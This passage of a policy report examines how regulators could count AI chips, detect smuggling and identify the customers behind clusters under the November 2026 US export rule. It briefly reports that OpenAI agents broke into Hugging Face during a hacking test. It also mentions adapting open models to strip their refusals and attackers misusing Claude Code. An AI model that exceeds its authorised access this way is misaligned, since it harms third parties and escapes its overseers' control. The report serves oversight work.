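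The computing power of the leading systems doubled every nine months, so a cluster that was the world's largest would have only a sixteenth of the new leader's computing power three years later. Electricity needs and hardware costs doubled roughly every year. Companies' share of the computing power in the dataset rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. The United States hosted about 75% of that computing power and China about 15%.

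Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It includes about 43% of Meta's, under 5% of Google's Nvidia H100s and none of Apple's. It covers at least a fifth of all H100s but less than 4% of the chips Google designs for itself. Companies that sell chips like to advertise their customers' clusters, but a company that builds for its own use gains little from announcing any system except its largest. A growth rate calculated from the dataset can still be accurate if these gaps stay roughly constant, but a regulator who used the dataset as a register would miss most of the capacity.

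Clusters in China are even harder to find, partly because China stopped submitting systems to the main public ranking of supercomputers in 2022. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat Epoch AI's figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds. Pilz and colleagues kept their search method for Chinese systems secret because Chinese web pages cited in earlier reports had later lost their contents or carried malware. A regulator that publishes its sources may likewise be unable to use them again.

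Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, studied who runs data centres outside the United States. They asked an AI search tool a standard question about each of 193 countries, reviewed the results by hand, and catalogued 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by investment value. Chinese companies operated 8% of the projects and 5% of the value, which the researchers consider an underestimate.

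These figures help to show which government could question an operator. Another firm estimated that 54% of the world's data centre capacity is in the United States. Adding 48% of the other 46% gives 76% of world capacity over which the US government might claim some legal authority, through either the territory or the operator. This calculation assumes that spending is a fair measure of compute, which is doubtful because building costs vary so much between countries. A host government might also contest the claim.

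The larger weakness is that Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects, with 36% of the value. A regulator would not know which company to contact about these projects. Some of them were only plans, and plans often change; 12% of all projects had met delays, cancellations or similar problems. Most announcements also omitted the number of chips.

### Sales records and customs data

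A regulator can ask to see a chip maker's internal sales records, which are much more detailed than its published accounts, but the records may identify only the first buyer. About a fifth of Nvidia's revenue in its latest financial year came from customers with headquarters in Taiwan, many of which presumably build servers. Nvidia estimated that 76% of its data centre revenue from these customers was for end customers in the United States and Europe. It bases such estimates on purchase orders, product specifications and similar evidence, so it is partly guessing where its chips go.

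Customs records cover shipments after the first sale, and the importing and exporting countries' records should match. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI says the gap is "consistent with" more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though the figures could also differ for other reasons, such as goods in transit or different valuations.

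World Trade Atlas' *AI compute supply chain* points out that the product codes are also too broad to separate AI chips from ordinary chips and PCs. A sudden rise in trade may have several causes. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reports that Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, 366% more than a year earlier. Malaysia may have been filling new data centres, buyers may have been hurrying to get ahead of the AI Diffusion Rule, or smugglers may have been stocking up.

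Looking only for shipments that name a controlled chip avoids most of this ambiguity but finds very little. C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced $13.4 million of such chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. That is less than half a percent of the gap in the Malaysian figures. Some of the entries had no weight or freight cost. C4ADS (2026) warns that its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. A search of this kind would miss any chips that smugglers declared as something else.

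### Estimates of smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3% of the world's AI compute but roughly a third of China's.

Epoch AI combined two estimates of the number. The first starts from the about 282,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors and journalists allege were diverted. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of these, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other involving Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Epoch AI reduced the total to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then increased it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, that investigators and journalists have detected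 between 10% and 80% of smuggling, most likely about 25%. This gives a median of 530,000. The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the volume each one handles, and gives 700,000.

The two results are close but not fully independent, because some of the same chips probably appear in both. No one has measured the detection rate. The older estimates are also related. Grunewald and Fist's report for the think tank CNAS (2025) covered 2024, ChinaTalk extended the report's figures to 2025, and Epoch AI borrowed much of the report's method for counting sellers. CNAS found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces and called the sellers' stock figures patchy and probably unreliable.

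| Estimate | Period | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

A higher figure came out in November 2026. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*. The article converts this to 1.5 to 2.1 million chips, counting only the power used by the chips themselves. If SemiAnalysis meant the power used by whole servers, the total would be only about 0.7 to 1 million chips, based on Epoch AI's wattages.

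Nvidia gives a far lower figure. A spokesperson quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* called diversion insignificant, at less than half of one percent in recent court cases. But court cases include only what prosecutors have found and charged. The allegations collected by Epoch AI amount to about 1.5% of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025, not counting undetected smuggling.

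### Electricity, permits and satellite images

Pilz and colleagues estimate a site's peak power demand by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's rated power, then by 2.03 to account for the rest of the computing equipment, and by a factor for cooling and electrical losses, which was about 1.10 in 2025. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so each one needs about 1.56 kilowatts in total. The estimates closely matched the figures that owners had published.

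A regulator can run this calculation backwards to estimate the number of chips from the electricity supply. Grid connection agreements and permits for backup generators give a site's maximum capacity, often before the chips arrive. Satellite images show construction and cooling equipment, and since nearly all the electricity turns into heat, the size of the cooling system gives another rough estimate of capacity.

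None of this shows how many of the halls are full, who owns the chips or who uses them. Small clusters are also easy to miss. A cluster at the limit in the November 2026 export rule, about 760 H100s, would need only 1.2 megawatts, which is not unusual for an ordinary data centre.

Sometimes a cluster can be detected over the internet. The Israeli security firm Lava identified 32 Nvidia B300 chips, which are barred from export to China, inside the network of the state-owned China Telecom. Nvidia's monitoring software revealed them, because it can often be reached from outside and does not always require a password. Setting a password would have hidden the chips. Tom's Hardware adds that Lava could not tell where they were located.

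### Inspections and location checks

An inspector can count chips directly if the holder agrees to a visit or a sales contract requires one. But counting labels is unreliable. In testimony to the US House science committee, Gregory Allen quoted a 2024 investigation by The Information, which found that smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines before an inspection. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case similarly allege that the defendants showed auditors substitute servers with transferred labels. Switching the machines on and reading the identity stored in each chip is more reliable.

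A chip can also help show where it is. A trusted "landmark" server sends it a request, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a five-millisecond round trip means that the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. Slow equipment can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but it can seem nearer only if somebody has copied its secret key. A five-millisecond round trip from a server in Kuala Lumpur would rule out Guangzhou, some 2,500 kilometres away, but not Singapore, about 300 kilometres away. It would not identify or locate the customer, who may be logging in from anywhere. If a chip never replies, it may be in China or it may be switched off.

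### The Chip Security Act

A bill before the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, would make such checks a condition of exporting advanced AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced it in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to none in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December 2026 the last senior lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include the Act in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law.

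The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. The strictness of this requirement depends on which mechanisms the department accepts, and the drafts have differed. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would have accepted periodic site audits, certificates from an American company that controls the chips, or location checks by landmark server. A later text filed with the House Rules Committee (2025) required location verification within a year. Legis1, describing the bill after the committee vote, gives a deadline of 180 days. If audits alone are enough, a dishonest holder could keep swapping labels.

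Opponents argue that the checks would make chips less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location features could compromise the systems that the chips run. This is a fair concern, since any function that answers outside requests gives an attacker something to attack. The risk depends on the design. A chip that only signs a short reply exposes much less than one that runs tracking software with wide access to the machine.

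Nvidia has also objected to "kill switches", which would let somebody disable a chip remotely. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, answers that the text explicitly forbids them. But the passage it quotes says only that nobody may read the Act as *requiring* a kill switch or a geofence (a mechanism that stops a chip working outside a permitted area). That would not prevent a company from adding one voluntarily.

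An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. That argument became much weaker on 30 November 2026, when Nvidia announced that it would require newer cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of chips for government audits. The announcement shows that tracking is feasible with a cooperative operator, but it is less clear whether tracking works against one that is trying to cheat. A condition on future exports also would not cover the millions of chips already abroad.

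### A registry of chips

In the kind of registry the Future of Life Institute asked for, the maker would record each chip's serial number and first buyer, the buyer and seller would both report every later sale, and the last owner would report the chip's destruction. An official could then look up any chip and ask the registered owner to produce it. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), the report with the 2024 smuggling estimate, offers draft wording for a narrower measure, a notification requirement for AI chips in the US export regulations.

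One objection is that a registry would create a black market in untracked chips. Any chip sold before the registry began would become more valuable to a buyer with something to hide. Owners could also declare working chips broken and sell them secretly. Old chips would not become obsolete quickly enough to solve the problem, since servers with Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, have recently tripled in price.

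But a black market already exists. Epoch AI finds that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. A registry would probably raise this premium, which would tempt more sellers but also leave malicious buyers with less compute for their money. To limit the damage, the rules could give owners of older chips a period to register them without penalty, and require anyone who reports a chip as destroyed to hand over the remains. The objection is a reason to design a registry carefully, but it does not show that having no records would be better.

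### A worked example: 40,000 chips and 30 megawatts

In a hypothetical case, sales records show that a cloud company, Larkfield Compute, has bought 40,000 H100s. The computing equipment at its declared sites draws 30 megawatts. Each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and network power but not cooling, so 30 megawatts is enough for about 21,000 chips. Roughly 19,000 seem to be missing.

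Before suspecting anyone, the regulator should check what the 30 megawatts measures. If it is average use, the peak may be higher. Pilz and colleagues found that peak power was about 1.5 times average power for supercomputers where they had both figures. That ratio would give a peak of 45 megawatts here, enough for about 32,000 chips. If another 8,000 chips arrived last month and are still in their boxes, the gap disappears. Other corrections would widen the gap. If the meter also includes cooling, only about 27 megawatts reaches the computing equipment, enough for 19,500 chips. If the sales record has the wrong model and the chips are B200s, which need about 2.1 kilowatts each, 30 megawatts would support only about 14,000.

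If a gap remains, it may have an innocent or a suspicious explanation.

| Explanation | What the regulator should find |
|---|---|
| Innocent: the chips await installation | Boxes in a warehouse and recent delivery notes |
| Innocent: many chips are idle | Installed machines that draw more power when switched on |
| Innocent: they stand in another company's data centre | A lease, and an operator who confirms it |
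| Innocent: Larkfield resold them lawfully | An invoice, and a buyer who can show the chips |
| Innocent: the order was cancelled or returned | A matching refund in the seller's accounts |
| Suspicious: the chips went to a forbidden destination | A buyer that nobody can find, or false export papers |
| Suspicious: Larkfield has a site it did not declare | Unexplained electricity use at an affiliate's address |
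| Suspicious: Larkfield is a front for another buyer | Too little space or power for 40,000 chips from the start |

The last entry resembles the Supermicro case, in which prosecutors allege that the company buying the servers "did not have the capacity to store or use" them. Comparing its orders with its electricity supply might have raised suspicion early.

Documents can be forged, so distinguishing between these explanations requires a physical check. The regulator gets the 40,000 serial numbers from the seller, asks Larkfield where each chip is now, and picks a random sample to inspect, including any in warehouses or with later buyers. Inspectors should visit all the chosen places on the same day, at short notice, so that nobody can move machines between them. They should read the chips' identities from the chips themselves while they are running.

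The sample can be small. If 19,000 of the 40,000 chips are missing, the chance that ten randomly chosen ones are all present is about 0.2%. If only 2,000 are missing, a sample of 60 still has a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. Larkfield could refuse the inspection, and a regulator without legal powers could not insist, but the seller could withhold the next delivery until the count is done.

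## Identifying the customers behind a cluster

Even if inspectors found all 40,000 of Larkfield's chips in the right halls, they would not know who was using them. Customers log in over the internet, and Larkfield might know only the first of several companies between it and the people running programs on the chips.

According to Mondaq, the AI Diffusion Rule that BIS wrote allowed for sites where different companies own the data centre, guard it, own the chips, control the logins and use the compute. A colocation operator normally has no contract with its tenant's customers and cannot see their accounts. The tenant may rent half its chips to a reseller, which buys compute in bulk and sells it in smaller amounts, and one of the reseller's customers may be a software company that runs models for its own clients. Because each contract names only two parties, a regulator that starts from the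 building may need four or five contracts, from as many countries, to identify the final user.

Ownership figures leave out rented compute, which is probably a large part of what Chinese companies use. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, thinks remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Nikkei Asia reporting cited in Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

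### From banks to cloud companies

Banks must check who their customers are, mainly to prevent money laundering. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a similar duty for companies that sell compute in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). A provider following the banks' method would establish the customer's identity from registration papers and the documents of whoever signs the contract. It would then look for the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the customer. It would compare these names with sanctions lists, ask what the customer wanted the compute for, and repeat the checks when something changed.

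Egan and Heim wanted to limit the duty to amounts of compute large enough to develop a leading model, with a threshold that the government would keep adjusting. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. Egan and Heim saw an advantage over bans on chip exports, because a government can't easily take back a chip once a buyer has it, but a cloud company can cut off or limit a customer's access at any moment.

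Beneficial ownership is the hardest part to establish. Suppose a company in Shanghai owns 60% of an investment fund, and the fund owns 40% of a customer in Singapore. The company's indirect stake in the customer is 24%, just under the 25% threshold in many ownership rules. But the company controls the fund, and if small investors hold the rest of the customer's shares, the fund probably controls the customer. A provider that only multiplies percentages would miss this control. To find it, the provider would need to know who appoints the directors and on whose instructions, which a public register may not show.

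In January 2024 BIS proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of every foreign customer, regardless of how much compute the customer used. They would also have had to verify the customer's beneficial owners, defined as people who own at least 25% of it or have substantial control over it. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to do the same checks, and the American company would have had to drop any reseller that did not. Cloud companies would also have had to tell the Commerce Department about any deal that could let a foreign customer train a large model capable of helping with cyberattacks.

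The proposal was not yet final when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the source of the reports on model training. The revocation did not affect the identity checks, which came from an order Trump signed in January 2021, so that half of the proposal could still become a rule.

BIS instead used its export powers. In May 2025 it warned suppliers about cloud companies, wherever located, that train models for firms based in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. Supplying chips to these companies was a "red flag" for possible military-intelligence or weapons use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). A year later BIS confirmed that its licence requirement for advanced chips applies to Chinese companies' subsidiaries wherever they are, according to Crowell's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend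 to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Neither step clearly covered Chinese companies that only rented chips.

### The rule of November 2026

The rule that BIS put into force on 19 November 2026 does deal with renting. In its announcement, BIS (2026) gave the aim as preventing companies from getting round existing chip restrictions through data centres in third countries. It added that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. (The text uses the administration's term "super intelligence" for AI, which can confuse a first-time reader.)

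A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it has "knowledge" that restricted companies get, or will get, more than 12,000,000 TPP of the data centre's compute. "Knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability. The limit is about 760 H100s, or five racks of Nvidia's newer GB200 systems, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or one of 24 countries under US arms embargoes, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Katten's list.

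The limit applies across linked data centres, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds that the rule does not clearly settle whether to add up the computing power rented by unrelated customers. If three Chinese start-ups each rent 300 H100s in the same building, each takes under 5 million TPP, but a cautious operator will count their combined total of over 14 million.

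Where a customer is registered does not matter if its parent is in a restricted country. The data centre's checks also have to cover "direct or indirect ownership or control", wording that BIS chose to stop companies from escaping "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". In practice, a data centre has to find out more than the licence test requires. For example, a 10% Chinese shareholder is not an ultimate parent, but the data centre has to know about the 10% stake to rule that out.

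The rule also covers work that others do for a restricted company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's explanation that this includes a customer from an unrestricted country that trains or helps to train models for a Chinese company, or provides models to one. Taken literally, this could include an Irish software firm that runs a chatbot on rented chips and has a Chinese retailer as a client. BIS does not seem to have explained how much of the Irish firm's compute would then count.

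#### What the supplier has to find out

The supplier has to "obtain and be able to provide sufficient information" about how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre refuses or cannot supply the information, that is a red flag, and the supplier is presumed to have "knowledge" unless it resolves the red flag before the sale. Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access* (2026) reads the presumption as also applying to the data centre when its own customers will not answer.

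The presumption stops sellers from protecting themselves by not asking, a familiar weakness of rules based on knowledge. But it only helps when information is missing. A supplier that receives a complete, plausible but false account of the customers has still done what the rule requires.

The duties continue after delivery. If, a year later, a data centre starts to serve a restricted customer above the limit, BIS treats the change as a transfer within the country, and the data centre needs permission even though no chip has moved. This applies to whoever has the chips, even a company that took no part in importing them. Katten notes that suppliers that ship without a licence must warn the recipient about this in writing.

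BIS also reinterpreted an older control. Since 2023, companies have needed a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" based in China. BIS now says this always covered data centres where such an entity was the main remote user, with more than 50% of total compute. A small site can therefore need a licence even if it is below 12,000,000 TPP. For example, a Chinese company that rents 400 of a data centre's 600 H100s uses only about 6.3 million TPP, but this is two-thirds of the site's compute.

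The limit in the new rule is easy to confuse with a condition Nvidia set earlier in November. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that Nvidia told data centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. An operator with 100,000 H100s could meet that condition and still rent 49,000 of them to Chinese customers, more than sixty times the new rule's limit.

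#### Deadlines, reports and an exemption

Data centres that already served restricted customers on a large scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stress that they must have the licence by then and that an application is not enough. They also note that the text does not define "significant volume of compute power", though BIS appears to mean the 12,000,000 TPP limit. Existing contracts get no permanent protection. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Chinese AI companies were trying to secure capacity abroad shortly before the rule came out. A contract they signed in early November may be usable for only three months.

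Separately from all this, chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence whoever will use them. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, on condition that the supplier reports each month's shipments to BIS by the first business day of the next month. National Law Review lists the contents:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
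- the final destination and any additional end users
- the product's name, stock number, export classification and TPP
- the quantity and the date.

These reports would fill in much of fields 1 to 5 of the model form above. But they describe shipments, so they would not show a customer that rents the same chips two years later. The exemption also applies only to the five-country licence. An American company's data centre in Malaysia still needs permission to serve a large Chinese customer (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

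Compute used only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products or content such as social media videos, is exempt from the new limit. A system that generates text, images or software does not qualify. The supplier has to report the customer, the amount of compute and the checks it made. BIS's introduction to the rule seems to contradict the rule itself, because it gives operators that serve recommender systems 90 days and then requires a licence. Katten advises companies to confirm that the exemption is available before relying on it. A more lasting problem is that the same chips can rank videos and train a language model on the same day, so somebody has to check what the customer does with the chips as well as who the customer is.

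Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* describes the rule as requiring overseas data centres to identify their end users. That is roughly its effect, but the companies keep most of the information they collect. BIS learns a customer's name from a licence application, from a recommender report, or by asking to see a supplier's file. The rule does not create a register of users that officials could search.

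### One order through four companies

Suppose Aldan, an American server maker, gets an order for 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips from Norhall, a data centre company in Norway. Norway is not among the five countries, so Aldan needs a licence only if Norhall will serve restricted customers above the limit. Each B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 of them are enough to exceed the limit.

Norhall's largest customer is Pellworm, an Irish reseller, which will take 1,000 of the chips. Pellworm has promised 400 of those, or 14.4 million TPP, to Quillon, a robotics company registered in Singapore. A company in Shenzhen owns Quillon through a holding company in the Cayman Islands.

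If everybody is honest, Aldan asks Norhall how it checks its customers and whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls any of them. Norhall passes the question to Pellworm, which passes it to Quillon. Quillon names its parent in Shenzhen, Pellworm and Norhall relay the answer to Aldan, and Aldan applies for a licence. Pellworm could also offer Quillon 333 chips instead of 400, which comes to 11,988,000 TPP. Aldan could then ship without a licence as long as Norhall had no other restricted customers.

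The chain can fail at each link.

| Who is deceived | How | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Pellworm | Quillon gives a local director as its owner | Payments from Shenzhen, or a request for the holding company's list of shareholders |
| Pellworm | Two Quillon affiliates each rent 200 chips, 7.2 million TPP apiece | Shared directors, bank accounts or login addresses |
| Norhall | Pellworm describes its customers as "European software firms" | A right in the contract to inspect Pellworm's customer list |
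| Aldan | Norhall sends an old customer list, from before Pellworm signed | Adding up the listed customers' chips, which would fall 1,000 short |
| BIS | Aldan files papers that it knows to be incomplete | Emails, or an employee who reports it |

Pellworm is best placed to find out the truth about Quillon but may have the weakest legal duty to do so. WilmerHale explains that the licence requirement falls on whoever possesses the hardware or is responsible for it. Pellworm owns no chips, so Norhall will have to bind it by contract. Katten recommends terms that forbid resale to restricted users and give the data centre rights to audit, suspend and terminate. A regulator with doubts about this order would do better to start with Pellworm than with Aldan, if Irish law gave it a way to ask.

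The chain can also fail when nobody lies about ownership. Quillon might be an independent Singaporean company that trains a model under contract for a client in Shenzhen. Even a perfect ownership check would clear it, and only asking whom the work was for would reveal the connection. Or the Shenzhen company might buy Quillon six months after Quillon signs. Norhall would then need a licence for chips that had been running lawfully in its halls. It might not hear of the sale unless Quillon had to report changes of ownership to Pellworm, and Pellworm had to report them to Norhall.

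### Whether BIS has the authority

In 2009, BIS advised that a company that rents out computing capacity is not exporting anything, because it ships no commodity, software or technology to the user. It repeated this advice in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new interim final rule narrows the advice for AI chips but does not withdraw it for cloud computing in general.

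BIS had also asked Congress for the power it now uses. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that the Act would let BIS regulate foreign persons' remote access to controlled items through the internet or cloud services. Representative Michael Lawler, a Republican, introduced the bill in 2025, arguing that controls on physical exports did not apply to remote access and so let China get around them. The House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* reports that a Senate version has sponsors from both parties, including Tom Cotton and Ron Wyden. The bill has not become law. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed a new statute, and considers it unclear whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule.

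BIS can argue that the rule still regulates hardware, because it requires a licence to sell, move or change the use of a chip and does not forbid renting out compute as such. Export rules have also long made licences depend on what a buyer will do with a product. This argument is strong for a new sale, such as Aldan's to Norhall, because chips cross a border.

BIS's legal case is weaker for chips that are already installed. BIS relies on its own regulations, which define an in-country transfer to include a change of end use within a foreign country. It is debatable whether a new customer's login changes the use of a chip that was always for rent. The case for the 90-day requirement looks weakest. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition these licences would lift. The stated penalty for going without one is that a data centre may "face future export restrictions",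 which reads more like a warning about future deliveries than a legal ban on the current service.

The claim about the 2023 control is even more contentious. If BIS is right that "for an entity" always included the main remote user, many companies in South-East Asia have been breaking the rules for three years without knowing it. BIS says they should report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's statements about these past deals "contestable". Given the advice of 2009 and 2014, a company could reasonably have thought that renting was lawful.

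Penalizing past rentals is also a doubtful tactic for a regulator that wants information. The companies that rented chips to Chinese customers between 2023 and 2026 hold records that would help it understand the trade. Few will volunteer them if doing so may lead to a penalty, and Katten advises talking to a lawyer before making any disclosure. The regulator would probably get more records if it promised not to punish companies that honestly report past rentals.

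The Remote Access Security Act would matter even if BIS's reading held up, because the new rule has a large gap. It applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, so by its terms it does not stop a Chinese company from renting compute inside the United States, as the National Law Review article on the new toaster points out. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, the Act aims to bring certain foreign access to compute hosted in the United States under export controls, and implementing it would require more know-your-customer checks. The unfinished proposal of January 2024 would have required American cloud companies to identify the same customers.

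### Objections to the checks

Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". The complaint has some force beyond China too, because in the invented order a Norwegian company may need permission from Washington to serve a Singaporean one. BIS has also said it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". Steptoe lists the possible consequences for such countries, including import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system. The gap for data centres on American soil makes the complaint harder to answer, since a foreign operator might lose a customer that an American one could lawfully accept.

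The usual reply is that the United States may set conditions on selling the chips because they depend on American technology. This is a good answer for future sales, since Norhall can refuse the conditions by buying something else, but a weaker one for chips Norhall bought before the conditions existed. According to The Tech Portal, Nvidia lobbied against the rule on the ground that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States. Nvidia has an interest in selling more chips, but the concern has some merit for security too. If customers move to data centres full of Chinese-designed chips, the United States loses the sale and its officials lose their right to ask who the users are.

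Privacy is a more practical worry. To buy chips, a data centre has to show its supplier how it checks customers and whether any of them have restricted owners. Its customer list is commercially valuable, its contracts may promise confidentiality, and the supplier probably also sells to its competitors. Individuals' privacy is less at risk than under the 2024 proposal, which would have applied to a foreign student renting one small server. Anyone who rents 760 H100s is a company, though tracing its owners does end with named people. An independent auditor could inspect the customer list and certify the findings to the supplier without revealing the names. BIS has not said whether it would accept such a certificate as "sufficient information", but companies can ask it to in comments until 19 January 2027.

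The burden will be heavier for small cloud companies than for hyperscalers, which already have staff who check customers against sanctions lists. A small company may have to rewrite its contracts, trace its customers' owners through several countries and track the total compute that each corporate group uses across all its linked sites. The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* warns that the Remote Access Security Act would probably also limit innovation in the United States. Identifying customers could have a similar effect if honest foreign customers decide that American chips are too much trouble.

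Few customers rent 760 H100s, so the limit spares nearly all of them from needing a licence, but it spares fewer of them from checks. A provider cannot know that four accounts with 200 chips each belong to the same parent unless it has looked into all four. A two-stage check would limit this work. The provider would ask every customer for its registration, parent company and source of payment, which takes minutes, and would trace ownership in full only for groups above perhaps a tenth of the limit, or about 76 H100s. A customer could still stay hidden by opening a dozen accounts of 70 chips under unrelated names, but it would need a dozen convincing companies, each with its own directors and bank account.

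## Judging whether a customer's computing could serve misuse

Suppose the provider links those dozen accounts to a single buyer with 840 chips. It now knows who the buyer is, but not what harm the buyer could do. That depends on the kind of misuse, because some kinds need over a million times as much compute as others.

### Routes to misuse

Training a large model in secret needs more computing than other kinds of misuse. Commercial developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a state that trained its own could leave the refusals out. Reaching 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in the 2024 BIS proposal, takes about 32,500 H100s running for 90 days. Few sellers can supply that many, so the buyer should appear in a register of large customers, though the register would miss an undeclared cluster of smuggled chips.

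Running many copies of a finished model takes much less computing than training one. At a few dozen chips per copy, 760 H100s can run about twenty copies, and each copy can serve many agents (programs that use a model to carry out a task step by step). In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. This was an accident, but a malicious actor could set up as many agents on purpose.

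Running 1,200 agents might not take many chips. If each agent wrote 50 tokens (pieces of words) a second and each token took 2 × 10^11 operations, together they would need 1.2 × 10^16 operations a second. About 120 H100s could supply this at a tenth of their peak speed. These figures are guesses, since OpenAI has not published the model's size, and processing the text that agents read would add to the total. But even six times as many chips would stay under the November 2026 limit.

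Extra chips can also make each agent more capable. *More compute, more capability*, from AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, shows that agents solve harder tasks when they can use more compute. Its results from March 2026 suggested that tests with modest compute limits understate what models can do in cyberattacks.

Adapting an openly released model takes so little compute that no register of clusters could be used to detect it. Anyone can download such a model and train it further, for instance to remove its refusals. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (one of the model's numbers) per token. Adapting a model of 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens therefore takes about 4 × 10^19 operations, which 16 H100s can do in about two hours. Training on a hundred times as many tokens would take about eight days.

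A thief can also hijack an honest customer's cloud account. In early 2025 Microsoft described a group it calls Storm-2139, which collected login details that customers had left exposed on the internet. The group used them to get into AI services, including Microsoft's own, and sold the access with instructions for making sexual images of celebrities. Identity checks do not help here because the named customer is genuine, and any entry in a register would name that customer rather than the thief.

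Some attackers need no chips of their own because they use a developer's model as ordinary customers. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. The compute belonged to Anthropic's suppliers, and the account would have been a tiny part of the load.

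| Route | Rough need in H100s | Would a register of large clusters and customers reveal it? | Who is best placed to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model with 10^26 operations | 32,500 for 90 days | Yes, unless nobody declared the cluster | The provider |
| Running many copies | Dozens to thousands | Only above the limit for listing customers | The provider |
| Adapting an open model | 16 for a few hours or days | No | Hardly anyone |
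| Hijacking an account | Whatever the victim may rent | No | The victim, from its bill |
| Using a developer's own service | None | No | The developer |

Both criminal cases above fall in the last two rows. A register works best against the route that only a rich and patient actor would choose, so officials should not take a register with no suspicious entries as a sign that nobody is misusing AI.

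### The arithmetic of a training run

To find the largest model a customer could have trained, multiply four numbers:

operations = chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × seconds

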